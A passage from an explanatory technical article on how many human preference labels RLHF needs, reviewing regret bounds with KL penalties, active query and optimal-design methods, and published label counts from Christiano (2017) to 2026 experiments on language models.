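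The first stage needs about eta² × D² × exp(B) labels and the second about (eta/epsilon) × exp(B), again times a logarithm. B is the range of the rewards. D², which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which the squared error on a single response can exceed the average squared error over the reference policy's responses. The first stage brings the error on every response below 1/eta. The intermediate policy then gives each response a probability within a factor of about 55 of what the final analysis needs, so the second batch of labels is representative.

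Poor coverage therefore increases only the number of labels needed in the first stage, and that number does not grow as epsilon shrinks. With eta = 10, epsilon = 0.01 and a D² of 10, about the lowest possible for ten features, each stage takes 1,000 labels if we leave out the exp(B) factor. If only one reference response in 10,000 has a feature that matters, D² is about 10,000 and the first stage takes a million labels, while the second still takes 1,000. The penalty does not remove the exponential dependence on the reward range, and a range of 5 multiplies all these label counts by 148.

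Two rounds of labelling are easy to organise because annotators don't have to wait for a model update after every few comparisons. But the procedure works only if the developer knows that the reference policy covers the relevant responses reasonably well.

### Logarithmic regret without a coverage assumption

The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues drops the coverage assumption by making the learner optimistic. After each round, their algorithm, KL-UCB, fits a reward function by least squares and adds a bonus to each response's estimated reward in proportion to the uncertainty of that estimate. It then samples from the policy that maximizes the reward plus the bonus, minus the KL penalty.

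Besides encouraging exploration, optimism helps the learner get feedback where its errors matter. The bound on the shortfall averages the squared error over an intermediate policy that the learner never runs. When every estimated reward is too high, this average is largest under the learner's own policy, so feedback on the responses that the learner shows reduces the errors in the bound.

The regret is at most of order eta × (eluder dimension) × log(N × T/delta), where N is the number of candidate reward functions. This bound grows with the logarithm of T because it adds up squared uncertainties.

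However, the learner in this theorem observes a noisy numerical reward after each response. Zhao and colleagues say that the result extends readily to preferences using techniques from dueling bandits, but they don't prove it. They also suggest that fast rates fit the experience of developers who have trained good chatbots on fewer than 100,000 samples. This is weak evidence, because those developers started from pretrained models that already wrote good responses, and nobody compared how many labels the same training needed with and without the penalty.

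### Greedy sampling

An uncertainty bonus is hard to compute for a large neural network, but Wu and colleagues prove that a learner with a KL penalty does not need one. In each round, their learner fits a reward function to all the labels so far. It then draws one response from the policy that is optimal for this estimate and the other from the reference policy. They call this greedy sampling because the learner acts on its best estimate without adjusting it for uncertainty.

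In an ordinary bandit, a greedy learner may never retry the best response if that response happens to do badly in its first few trials. A KL penalty prevents this. Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy for any reward function multiplies each reference probability by a factor between exp(−eta) and exp(eta). At eta = 1, a response that the reference policy gives 10% of the time keeps a probability of at least 3.7%. Labels on the reference policy's responses therefore provide some coverage of every policy that could be optimal.

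The proof applies directly to one-bit preference labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, regret is at most of order exp(eta) × (eluder dimension) × log(N × T/delta). Wu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the general preference model.

The factor exp(eta) is 2.7 at eta = 1 but 22,000 at eta = 10. If all other factors are equal, exp(eta) × log(T) at eta = 10 falls below sqrt(T) only after about 340 billion rounds. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) quotes the bound with a larger factor, eta × exp(2 × eta), which is 4.9 billion at eta = 10.

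For a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues state the constants in full. The number of labels that guarantees an error of epsilon is

6 × eta × exp(2 × eta + 1) × C × log(N/delta) / epsilon

where C is 1 if the reference policy wrote all the responses. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, 95% confidence and an error of 0.1, this gives 12,000 labels at eta = 1 and 7.8 trillion at eta = 10. The first number is a plausible budget, which is unusual for a theorem with all its constants included, but it applies to a much stronger penalty than developers normally use.

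Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A simple example suggests that the regret of greedy sampling can include such a factor. Suppose eta is 10, and the reference policy gives a response with a reward of 1 once in 22,000 times and otherwise gives a response with a reward of 0. The best policy would give the good response about half the time. A greedy learner that assigns a reward of 0 to any response it has no labels for keeps sampling from the reference policy until the good response appears. At two responses per round, this takes about 11,000 rounds on average. Each of those rounds adds 0.07 to the regret, for a total of about 760. An optimistic learner would assume that the untried response has a reward of 1 and give it half the time from the start.

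In the simulations, with six possible responses and five features, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods. But all the simulations used eta = 1, where the exponential factor hardly matters.

Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factor in the reward range slows the rate in T. Both results are consistent with this conjecture, since the two-stage procedure has the factor exp(B), and Wu and colleagues keep the range at 1, where the factor is small.

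### A hundred responses and a million rounds

Ji and colleagues determine the best possible penalised regret almost exactly for a much simpler problem. The learner chooses among K responses to a single prompt, has no features that would let it generalise from one to another, and observes a noisy numerical reward between 0 and 1 on average. With a version of KL-UCB, the regret is at most of order

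- eta × K × log²(T) if eta is at most sqrt(T/K)
- sqrt(K × T × log(T)) if eta is larger than that.

The lower bounds are eta × K × log(T/(eta² × K)) and, up to a factor of log(K), sqrt(K × T), so no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors in either regime.

If the learner divides T rounds evenly among K responses, it can estimate each reward to within about sqrt(K/T). When eta times this error is well below 1, the error barely changes the policy, and the loss is quadratic in the error. When the product is well above 1, the error can switch the policy from one response to another, as it would without a penalty. For a given eta, the fast regime therefore begins after about eta² × K rounds.

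With K = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the boundary of the fast regime is at eta = 100, so eta = 10 is well inside it. The table sets constants to 1 and uses natural logarithms. It also includes the square-root bound, which holds at any eta because its proof doesn't use the penalty.

| Rounds | Square-root bound | Logarithmic bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37,000 | 191,000 | 4,600 |
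| 100 million | 430,000 | 340,000 | 9,200 |
| 10 billion | 4.8 million | 530,000 | 14,000 |

The logarithmic bound is five times as large as the square-root bound at a million rounds and becomes smaller only after about 57 million. Ji and colleagues suspect that one of its two logarithms appears only because the guarantee must hold with high probability. Without that logarithm, the bound would be about 14,000 at a million rounds. The logarithmic bound is still much smaller than the general 2025 bound, which for this problem is proportional to K² and comes to 19 million, more than the total number of rounds.

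With the penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over many responses, so the learner has to estimate all their rewards. This is harder than finding one good response and ignoring the others, which is enough without the penalty. In the hard case used for the lower bound, half of the responses have rewards above or below 1/2 by about sqrt(K/t). After t rounds, the learner still can't determine whether the reward is above or below 1/2 for a constant fraction of these responses. Each of them adds about eta/t to the regret per round, for a total of about eta × K/t, and summing over the rounds gives eta × K × log(T).

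Ji and colleagues also ran simulations with four responses and a million rounds. Without a penalty, the worst-case regret grew as sqrt(T). With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, and it slowed more for smaller values of eta.

The feedback in this model is a numerical reward with unit noise, which has a Fisher information of 1, and a preference label carries less information than that. If rewards stay between 0 and 1, a learner would need perhaps four or five times as many preference labels as numerical rewards to measure the reward gaps equally well. With a wider range, it could need hundreds of times as many. This conversion is rough, and Ji and colleagues prove nothing about preference labels.

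### Low penalised regret and low reward

A policy can have zero penalised regret and still give poor responses most of the time. Suppose the reference policy gives the same 100 responses equally often, eta is 10, and one response has a reward of 0.1 while the rest have 0. The best penalised policy picks the good response only 2.7% of the time, because picking it more often would raise the KL penalty by more than the expected reward. Over a million rounds, this policy has zero penalised regret, but its total reward is 97,000 lower than if it had always picked the good response. The usual regret bound for a learner without a penalty is sqrt(K × T), or 10,000 here if we ignore constants.

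Ji and colleagues warn that logarithmic penalised regret need not imply the best ordinary regret. Raising eta reduces the difference between the two but removes the saving in labels. If the reference policy gives the best response with probability p, the best penalised policy's plain reward is at most log(1/p)/eta below that of the best response. Guaranteeing a plain-reward error of about epsilon therefore requires an eta of about log(1/p)/epsilon. Substituting this into the label count of eta/epsilon gives log(1/p)/epsilon² labels, which is the slow 1/epsilon² rate again.

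Whether the penalty reduces the labels needed thus depends on what the developer wants. RLHF often damages abilities the model had before, so staying close to the reference policy can be a goal in itself. For a developer with that goal, the faster rate does mean fewer labels. A developer who cares only about reward, and uses the penalty to protect against errors in the reward model, has no guarantee of needing fewer.

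### How new responses improve coverage

The penalty also helps explain why online training works well without deliberate exploration. Kim and colleagues study on-policy DPO, a form of online learning in which the current policy generates both responses in every pair. After each batch, the developer fits a new policy to that batch alone but still uses the original reference policy in the penalty.

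Kim and colleagues assume that the best policy equals the reference policy times exp(weights × features), normalised, and that the weights have length at most R. A good fit moves the learner's weights closer to those of the best policy, so the next batch contains more of the responses that the best policy would give. This makes the next fit better still. They call this the coverage improvement principle.

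Leaving out constants, their bound on one step is

(new distance)² = R² × (coverage factor at the old distance) / (batch size)

The coverage factor measures how poorly a policy at a given distance covers the best policy's responses, and it can grow exponentially with the distance. Suppose the factor equals exp(distance), R is 5 and each batch has 2,500 labels. The distance then falls from 5 to 1.2 after the first batch, 0.18 after the second and 0.11 after the third. If the reference policy had generated all 7,500 pairs, the formula would give a distance of 0.70.

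Learning from the reference policy's responses takes at least about C/epsilon² labels in the worst case, where C is the coverage factor at distance R. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/epsilon² and C × log(R/epsilon). For R = 10, C = exp(R) and epsilon = 0.1, learning from the reference policy's responses takes at least about 2.2 million labels, and on-policy DPO takes about 100,000. Both need at least about C labels to get started.

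Here epsilon is the distance between the learned and the correct weights, which is why 1/epsilon² reappears. The KL divergence from the best policy is at most the square of this distance, and the shortfall in the penalised objective is the divergence divided by eta. Measured by that shortfall, both learners have the fast rate. On-policy sampling stops the coverage factor from multiplying the number of labels needed for high precision.

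The comparison assumes that eta is about equal to R, which keeps the rewards in a narrow range. It also leaves out the theorem's constants, which multiply the on-policy count by at least 280,000 with ten features, before counting logarithmic factors. Kim and colleagues report that on-policy DPO also beat offline DPO in experiments on language models. The Google DeepMind experiments mentioned earlier suggest that coverage may be only part of the reason.

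The analysis suggests spending more labels on the first and last batches than on those in between, because the first must overcome poor coverage and the last determines the final precision. If the coverage factor grows fast enough with distance, this schedule reduces the number of rounds from order log(R/epsilon) to order log(R).

Kim and colleagues also propose a method that needs only two rounds. In each round, half of the data comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, which the developer computes before training so that it covers every direction in feature space. The method needs on the order of d × R²/epsilon² labels, with no coverage factor, when the error is measured in a norm that depends on the best policy. But computing the distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is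 not feasible for the full range of texts a language model can write.

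## Can choosing which pairs to label reduce the number?

So far, every round has used one label. But a model can answer a prompt without anyone judging the answer, so a learner may need far fewer labels than rounds. Query complexity is the number of rounds, out of T, in which the learner obtains a label. A developer can also start from a large pool of unlabelled pairs and send annotators only the most useful ones.

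### Asking only when in doubt

Suppose a learner has a confidence interval for the reward gap between two responses. If the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.9, the first response is almost certainly better, and the learner can show it without asking for a label. If it runs from −0.2 to 0.6, either response could be better, so the learner asks for one.

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, apply this idea to any number of responses. Their algorithm, AURORA, works as follows:

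1. It keeps every preference function that fits the past labels well enough.
2. For a new prompt, it lists the responses that at least one of these functions ranks best.
3. If the list has one response, it shows that response and asks for nothing.
4. Otherwise it draws two responses from the list, asks for a label and updates.

As long as the true function is among those AURORA keeps, rounds without a label add no regret. At first, AURORA draws responses uniformly from the list. Once its estimate of accumulated regret reaches about sqrt(T), it starts to favour responses that look better, which keeps total regret on the order of sqrt(T) even on hard problems.

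The number of labels depends on Delta, the smallest gap between the best and second-best responses to any prompt. Once the intervals are narrower than Delta, the learner can always tell which response is best. Sekhari and colleagues summarise their regret bound as min(sqrt(T), d/Delta) and their label count as min(T, d²/Delta²), where T is the number of prompts and d is the eluder dimension. With d = 10 and Delta = 0.1, the label count is 10,000 whether users send 100,000 prompts or 10 million.

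These summaries leave out large factors. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the label bound for a linear reward with A responses per prompt is A³ × d⁵/Delta², or 640 million labels for four responses. The proof also restricts reward gaps to between −1 and 1, and a wider range would multiply the bound by powers of kappa.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) removes the dependence on A for linear rewards. Its algorithm, APPO, picks the response with the highest optimistic estimate, pairs it with a random one, and requests a label only if the gap between the two is too uncertain. The uncertainty threshold ensures that when APPO skips the label, the chosen response falls short of the best by less than Delta. Every suboptimal response falls short by at least Delta, so the chosen response must be optimal. The regret is of order d²/Delta and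 the label count is of order d²/Delta², and neither grows with T.

There are three catches:

- The learner has to know Delta in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values, but each trial would need labels of its own.
- The regret counts only the first response. Under average regret, the random opponent would add a loss in every round, so a deployed system would have to hide it whenever it doesn't need a label.
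- The threshold is proportional to the smallest slope of the logistic curve, so the label count hides a factor of kappa². At an R_max of 5, this turns 10,000 labels into about 226 million.

No query rule can save labels on every problem. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any algorithm with worst-case regret of order sqrt(A × T) needs on the order of T labels on some problem with Delta = sqrt(A/T). With four responses (A) and 100,000 rounds (T), that Delta is about 0.006.

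### Delta and near-identical responses

Gaps that small are common, because language models often write two responses that differ only in a synonym. If the reward gap between them is 0.01, d²/Delta² gives a million labels for ten features, and if it is 0.001, 100 million. Yet picking the wrong response lowers the reward only by that gap.

Ji and colleagues define Delta as the smallest nonzero gap, so exact ties do no harm, but near ties can make the guarantee useless. Sekhari and colleagues' main theorem requires a single best response to every prompt, so it does not cover exact ties for first place.

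Delta also tends to shrink as the developer adds prompts, because it is a minimum over prompts. Suppose the gap between a prompt's two best responses is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Among 10,000 prompts, the smallest gap will typically be about 0.0002, and the formula then gives 2.5 billion labels.

Sekhari and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't assume a minimum gap and depends instead on how many prompts have a gap below some epsilon. AURORA doesn't need to know epsilon, and the bound holds for whichever value makes it smallest. But the bound on the number of labels includes a term proportional to the square of the number of these prompts. With four responses, ten features and 100,000 rounds, this term alone exceeds the number of rounds if more than about 200 prompts, or 0.2%, have gaps below epsilon.

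A developer could instead ignore gaps that are too small to matter. If we replace Delta in Ji and colleagues' threshold with an acceptable error epsilon, then by their argument each unlabelled response falls short of the best one by less than epsilon. The number of labels is then of order d²/epsilon², which is the usual sample complexity. So the query rule needs far fewer labels than labelling every round of a long deployment, but not many fewer than a learner that stops collecting labels once its policy is good enough.

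### Optimal design with two features

Optimal experimental design reduces the number of labels in a different way, by choosing pairs that together provide the most information about the weights. Suppose a reward has two features, accuracy and length. Every pair in a large pool differs by one unit in just one of them, which is length in 90% of pairs and accuracy in 10%. If all the pairs are near-ties, each label has a Fisher information of 1/4 about one weight. With 400 labels, a developer gets:

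| Selection | Length pairs | Accuracy pairs | Standard error, length weight | Standard error, accuracy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 360 | 40 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Even split | 200 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Random selection would need 2,000 labels to measure the accuracy weight as precisely as the even split does.

Two criteria are common, and the even split is best under both in this example. A D-optimal design minimises the volume of the joint confidence region for the weights, which is the same as maximising the determinant of the information matrix. Here the determinant is the product of the information about each weight, so it is 90 × 10 = 900 for random selection and 50 × 50 = 2,500 for the even split. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any predicted reward gap, which the even split reduces from 0.1 to 0.02.

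The same reasoning applies to choosing prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 involves a feature that no other prompt shares, 100 labels on uniformly chosen prompts will miss it 90% of the time, but a learner that seeks the widest confidence interval will find that prompt early. Das and colleagues proposed an active method of this kind in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024). According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026), this method relies on G-optimal design and has a worst-case guarantee, typically of order d/sqrt(T), for the shortfall on the worst prompt.

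The benefit of active selection depends on whether the shortfall is measured on the worst prompt or averaged over all 1,000. A learner that never sees the rare prompt can have a large shortfall on it forever, but that shortfall counts for only a thousandth as much in the average. Active selection is therefore most valuable when rare prompts are important, as they might be in medicine, and may help little when a developer cares about average quality.

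### Uncertain about the size or about the sign

Zhao and Jun object that D- and G-optimal designs are based only on the width of each confidence interval. If the interval for one reward gap runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and the interval for another runs from −0.3 to 0.9, both criteria rate the first gap as more uncertain. But the first interval is entirely above zero, so it is already clear which response has the higher reward. Only the second comparison is unresolved, because its interval includes zero.

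Their greedy rule selects the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty, which is half the interval's width minus the absolute value of the estimated gap. This is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the rule selects the second.

For example, suppose the accuracy weight is 1 and the length weight is 0.1, and the developer only wants to know the sign of each. At 5% significance and 80% power, the usual test needs 34 labels for accuracy and about 3,100 for length. A design that splits labels evenly needs about 6,300 in total, because half of them go to accuracy, which needs only 34. The greedy rule should need little more than 3,100. With nine features of weight 1 and one of weight 0.1, the totals are about 31,000 for the even split and 3,400 for the greedy rule. More generally, Zhao and Jun prove that if d − 1 weights are 1 and the last is epsilon, the G-optimal method needs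 on the order of d/epsilon² labels and the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/epsilon².

The saving disappears if the reward model has to trade off accuracy against length, because that trade-off depends on the sizes of both weights. The guarantee also applies only to the pairs in the pool.

For pools in general, Zhao and Jun analyse a second algorithm that works in rounds. It chooses a design for the pairs whose sign is still uncertain, collects labels, drops the pairs it has settled, and repeats with twice the precision. The main term of its label count is proportional to a quantity called rho*, which they define as follows:

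- For each pair, take the variance of the estimated reward gap, per label, and divide it by the square of the true gap.
- Take the largest of these ratios over all pairs.
- Choose the allocation of labels that makes this largest ratio as small as possible.

In the example with weights of 1 and 0.1, the best allocation gives about 1% of the labels to accuracy and 99% to length, and rho* is about 406. If both weights were 1, rho* would be about 10. Most earlier bounds would be the same in both cases because they depend only on quantities such as d and T.

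Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound. Any method that classifies every pair correctly with probability at least 1 − delta, whatever the true weights, needs on average at least

8 × rho* × log(1/(2.4 × delta)) / kappa

labels. Kappa is about 5 in the example, so with 95% confidence this gives about 1,350. The main term of the upper bound matches the lower bound up to constants, logarithms and a factor of kappa/8, which is 19 when the largest gap is 5 but about 2,750 when it is 10.

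The other terms of the upper bound are much larger in this example. The algorithm begins with a warm-up phase to get a rough estimate of the weights, and the formula for the length of this phase gives about 90,000 labels for two features. Setting the length also requires knowing the smallest slope of the logistic curve at the true weights. After the main phase, the algorithm has to collect a second, independent set of labels on all the pairs it selected, because the confidence bound doesn't hold for pairs chosen in response to earlier labels. The greedy rule avoids these requirements, but it has a proven advantage only in the example with separate features.

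The difficulty here also depends on delta, which Zhao and Jun define as the smallest gap in any pair of responses, not just the best two, so even a near-tie between two bad responses makes the problem harder.

### Selecting pairs in batches

A learner that picks one pair at a time keeps annotators waiting for updates. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine random exploration with batches of labels. Their method compares whole trajectories and assumes a linear reward:

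1. The learner draws a reward function at random from a normal distribution around its current estimate, with more spread in directions it knows less about.
2. It trains a policy for this reward function. It then pairs a trajectory from that policy with one from a policy trained on the estimate itself.
3. It repeats these steps without asking for labels, until labelling every new pair would multiply the determinant of the information matrix by a set factor.
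4. It selects pairs one by one, each time taking the pair that raises the determinant most, and stops when the selection provides as much information as the whole batch would. If that never happens, it stops at about the size of the batch.
5. Annotators label the selected pairs in parallel, and the learner updates its estimate.

In the accuracy and length example, a batch of 1,000 pairs would contain about 900 that differ in length and 100 that differ in accuracy. Collecting 300 labels for each kind of pair gives the same determinant, so the learner needs 600 labels instead of 1,000. However, with only 100 accuracy pairs in the batch, each must be labeled three times, and the calculation treats those labels as independent.

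Random exploration replaces the uncertainty bonus of earlier methods, which is computationally intractable to maximise over policies in multi-step problems. But its regret bound, of order sqrt(kappa × d³ × T), is larger by a factor of sqrt(d) than Li and colleagues' bound for single responses. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T. For example, ten features of unit scale and 100,000 rounds require at most about 130 batches if each batch doubles the determinant.

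The theorem doesn't guarantee fewer labels. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that, by Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound, achieving regret of order sqrt(T) can require on the order of T labels. Their evidence for a saving is an experiment on balancing a pole on a simulated cart. Over ten runs, the version with optimal design reached the highest reward, and they report that it used significantly fewer labels. The simulator's reward function generated all the labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about human annotators.

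### A language model that labels its own easy cases

Ji and colleagues tested a practical version of their query rule, called ADPO, on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter language model. ADPO treats the model's predicted reward gap as a measure of confidence. If the gap is below 1.5, ADPO looks up the label. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed, but the text and results match this description.) A gap of 1.5 corresponds to a win probability of 82%, so by the model's own estimate, up to 18% of these pseudo-labels could differ from an annotator's choice.

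The dataset had about 62,000 labelled pairs. Ji and colleagues call the labels human, but they probably came from a model, because the preference data normally used for Zephyr are ratings by GPT-4. The scores below are averages over six standard benchmarks.

| Training | Labels | Average score | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 |
| DPO, partway through | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 |
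| DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 43,000 | 58.50 | 41.79 |

ADPO had the highest average with about half the labels. But plain DPO came within 0.06 points of its own final score with slightly more than half, so most of the second half of the data added little on these benchmarks. Without pseudo-labels, ADPO scored below partly trained DPO even though it used more labels. Selection alone therefore didn't help, and the gain must come from training on the model's own predictions.

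ADPO's gain in average score over full DPO comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. ADPO scored 3.6 points higher there, but averaged 61.7 on the other five benchmarks, compared with 62.0 for DPO. Ji and colleagues tried four thresholds on these benchmarks, and 1.5 gave the best results. At a threshold of 1.0, ADPO used only 16,000 labels, but its average fell to 58.1.

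### Active selection on simulated and human labels

Zhou and Biyik (2026) compare active and random selection more directly in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They trained small neural reward models on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running and solving mazes. Each learner started with eight labelled pairs and chose 60 more from a pool of 150,000. The labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, so about 5–15% of them were wrong.

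The active learners chose the pair with the highest expected information gain. To estimate it, a learner samples several plausible reward models and looks for pairs where each model predicts a clear winner but the models differ on which response wins. If half of them give the first response a 95% chance of winning and the other half give it 5%, a label is expected to provide 0.71 bits of information. If they all give it 50%, the label provides no information about which model is right, because their predictions are identical.

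Zhou and Biyik tested five ways of drawing plausible models. They scored each by how well it predicted unseen labels over the course of training, and compared active with random selection:

| How the learner represents uncertainty | Gain from active selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
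| PreferenceEKF, their own method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing which pairs to label significantly improved three methods, but not PreferenceEKF, which had the highest average score. Even with random pairs, PreferenceEKF scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with active selection, so switching from the ensemble to PreferenceEKF helped more than choosing the ensemble's pairs. The selection rule also mattered. When the learners instead chose the pairs with the most variable or most uncertain predictions, neither PreferenceEKF nor Monte Carlo sampling did better than with random pairs. The policies that Zhou and Biyik trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward model.

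Zhou and Biyik then repeated the comparison with labels from crowdworkers. No method predicted these labels well, and none of the five active variants beat random selection. They suggest that the workers' preferences differed from one another, which a method designed for a single annotator would struggle to represent. They didn't test this explanation, and labeling errors that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe could have had a similar effect.

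PreferenceEKF represents its uncertainty with a single bell curve, so it can't represent two competing accounts of what people want. An ensemble can represent both and did no better, so this limitation can't be the whole problem. But each model in the ensemble still assigns one reward to each trajectory, so none can represent two groups of people who want different things.

Disagreement among annotators could also make Zhao and Jun's greedy rule waste labels, because the rule favours pairs with small estimated gaps. If half the annotators prefer each response, the estimated gap stays near zero and the interval around it always includes zero. The rule would keep choosing that pair, even though more labels could not settle which response is better.

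## How many labels have experiments on language models needed?

For the 4,096 language-model features that Li and colleagues used, the d²/epsilon² rule gives 1.7 billion labels for an error of 0.1, even with every constant set to 1. Published projects have used far fewer, from a few thousand human labels to a little over a million.

### What the published counts include

The modern method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players, not language models. Annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long and needed 3–5 seconds per choice, so 700 labels took less than an hour. Text takes much longer to judge. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI paid for thousands of hours of labelling to get about 65,000 comparisons,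 or at least roughly two minutes each.

Between these two projects, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 to write in a given style and to summarise. The largest human dataset in the table below is from Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a chat model trained on weekly batches of labels.

The 2026 counts come from research papers, not developers of commercial models. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) and *RightDiff* (2026) train reward models on public collections of pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) tests a rule for selecting small sets of pairs. The table also includes Google DeepMind's experiment with simulated labels, by Asghari and colleagues.

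| Year | Work | Labels | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (history) | Christiano and colleagues | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | Human choices between two video clips |
| 2019 (history) | Ziegler and colleagues | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | Human choices of the best of four texts |
| 2020 (history) | Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | Human choices between two summaries |
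| 2022 (history) | Ouyang and colleagues | 33,000 prompts | Human rankings of 4–9 responses, or 200,000 to 1.2 million correlated pairs |
| 2022 (history) | Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets | 166,353 | Human choices between two chat responses |
| 2023 (history) | *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | Human choices collected by Meta; 2,919,326 pairs with public datasets |
| 2026 | *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* | 175 | Pairs selected from 1,000 prompts to train GPT-2-large |
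| 2026 | Asghari and colleagues | Under 20,000, against 200,000 offline | Choices by a simulator |
| 2026 | *RightDiff* | 55,000 from a pool of 109,000 | Human labels, partly human-checked pairs, and code with deliberate bugs |
| 2026 | *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* | 99,926 for training, 148,211 in all | Public pairs, many of them labelled by AI |

These numbers aren't directly comparable. If four texts are equally good, choosing the best one provides as much information as 1.5 independent pairwise labels. Ziegler and colleagues gave 5% of their queries to five people each and counted every answer, so their 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 distinct queries. Anthropic's count leaves out ties and the weakest preferences, according to the company's description quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), so its annotators made more judgements than the count shows.

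Papers report different sizes for OpenAI's dataset of summary comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives 92,000, and *Llama 2* gives 176,625. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) counts 92,842 in the training part of the public release and another 84,625 in the validation parts, so the *Llama 2* figure probably includes data meant for evaluation.

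The recent counts also include fewer human judgements than their size suggests. In one part of the data for *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, 89% of the pairs come from two versions of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, so a reward model trained on such data learns mostly GPT-4's preferences.

### How Google DeepMind's algorithm works

Asghari and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Gemma 9B, a Google language model with nine billion parameters. Their 200,000 training prompts covered subjects from coding to reading comprehension.

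Three of their four algorithms are the offline, periodic and online methods described earlier. The fourth, information-directed exploration, adds an estimate of uncertainty to online learning. For each batch of 64 prompts, it does the following:

1. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model, called heads, each predict the win probability for every pair.
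3. The algorithm selects the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the heads.
4. The simulated annotator picks a winner.
5. The reward model and its heads each take a small step towards predicting that choice.
6. The reward model scores the responses, and the language model updates mainly on those with the highest and lowest scores. It then does the same for 64 further prompts without any labels.

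Each head combines a fixed random network with one that learns from the labels. The fixed networks make the heads' initial predictions differ, and these differences should persist for responses unlike any in the labelled data. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the model's size.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would reveal almost nothing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

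This selection rule has a mixed record. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 with a much smaller ensemble, and it did worse than random selection on some tasks. Zhou and Biyik's experiments in 2026 were also discouraging for rules based on the variance of predictions. DeepMind's ensemble may do better because it is larger and is built on a pretrained language model.

### The affirmative nudge

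Earlier online methods tended to collapse, with the win rate falling sharply after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and reverting to an earlier version of the model avoided it, but both gave worse results. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive constant, the affirmative nudge, to the signal that trains the language model:

signal for a response = predicted probability that it wins − 1/2 + nudge

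Suppose the reward model gives response A a 70% chance of beating B. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.20 for A and −0.20 for B. An illustrative nudge of 0.05 changes them to +0.25 and −0.15, so the update raises A's probability more strongly than it lowers B's.

Adding a positive constant to every signal may help because the experiments sample each token from the five most likely ones. Rewarding everything the model samples therefore shifts probability away from unlikely tokens, which could keep the text from degenerating. If the model drew its responses from its full distribution, the constant would have no effect on average, because raising the probability of some responses would cancel out against raising the probability of others. Asghari and colleagues show that the constant helps but don't show why.

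### Ten times fewer labels

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. The win rate is the simulator's probability that the trained model's response beats the original model's, averaged over 1,000 unseen prompts. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration achieved two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts.

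Part of the saving comes from using the reward model more. The new algorithm generates about 32 responses per label and scores them with the reward model, whereas the offline method generates about four per label, two for the annotator and two for training the policy. That is roughly 640,000 responses for the new algorithm's 20,000-label run and 800,000 for the offline method's 200,000-label run. By this rough count, the new algorithm needs fewer labels without generating far more text. Asghari and colleagues found that online updates without a reward model did much worse than their online algorithm.

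The tenfold figure is for the whole method, including the nudge, frequent updates and choice of pairs. Online learning without the uncertainty estimate also did much better than offline learning, so selecting informative pairs accounts for only part of the gain.

Other experiments support the direction of the result. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the agents did poorly. One learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline learning on summarization, using 60,000 human labels for each model. People preferred the online model's summaries about 65% of the time on two datasets, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for one of them. Online and offline learning did equally well on the style tasks, where 5,000 labels were enough.

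### Testing the thousandfold projection

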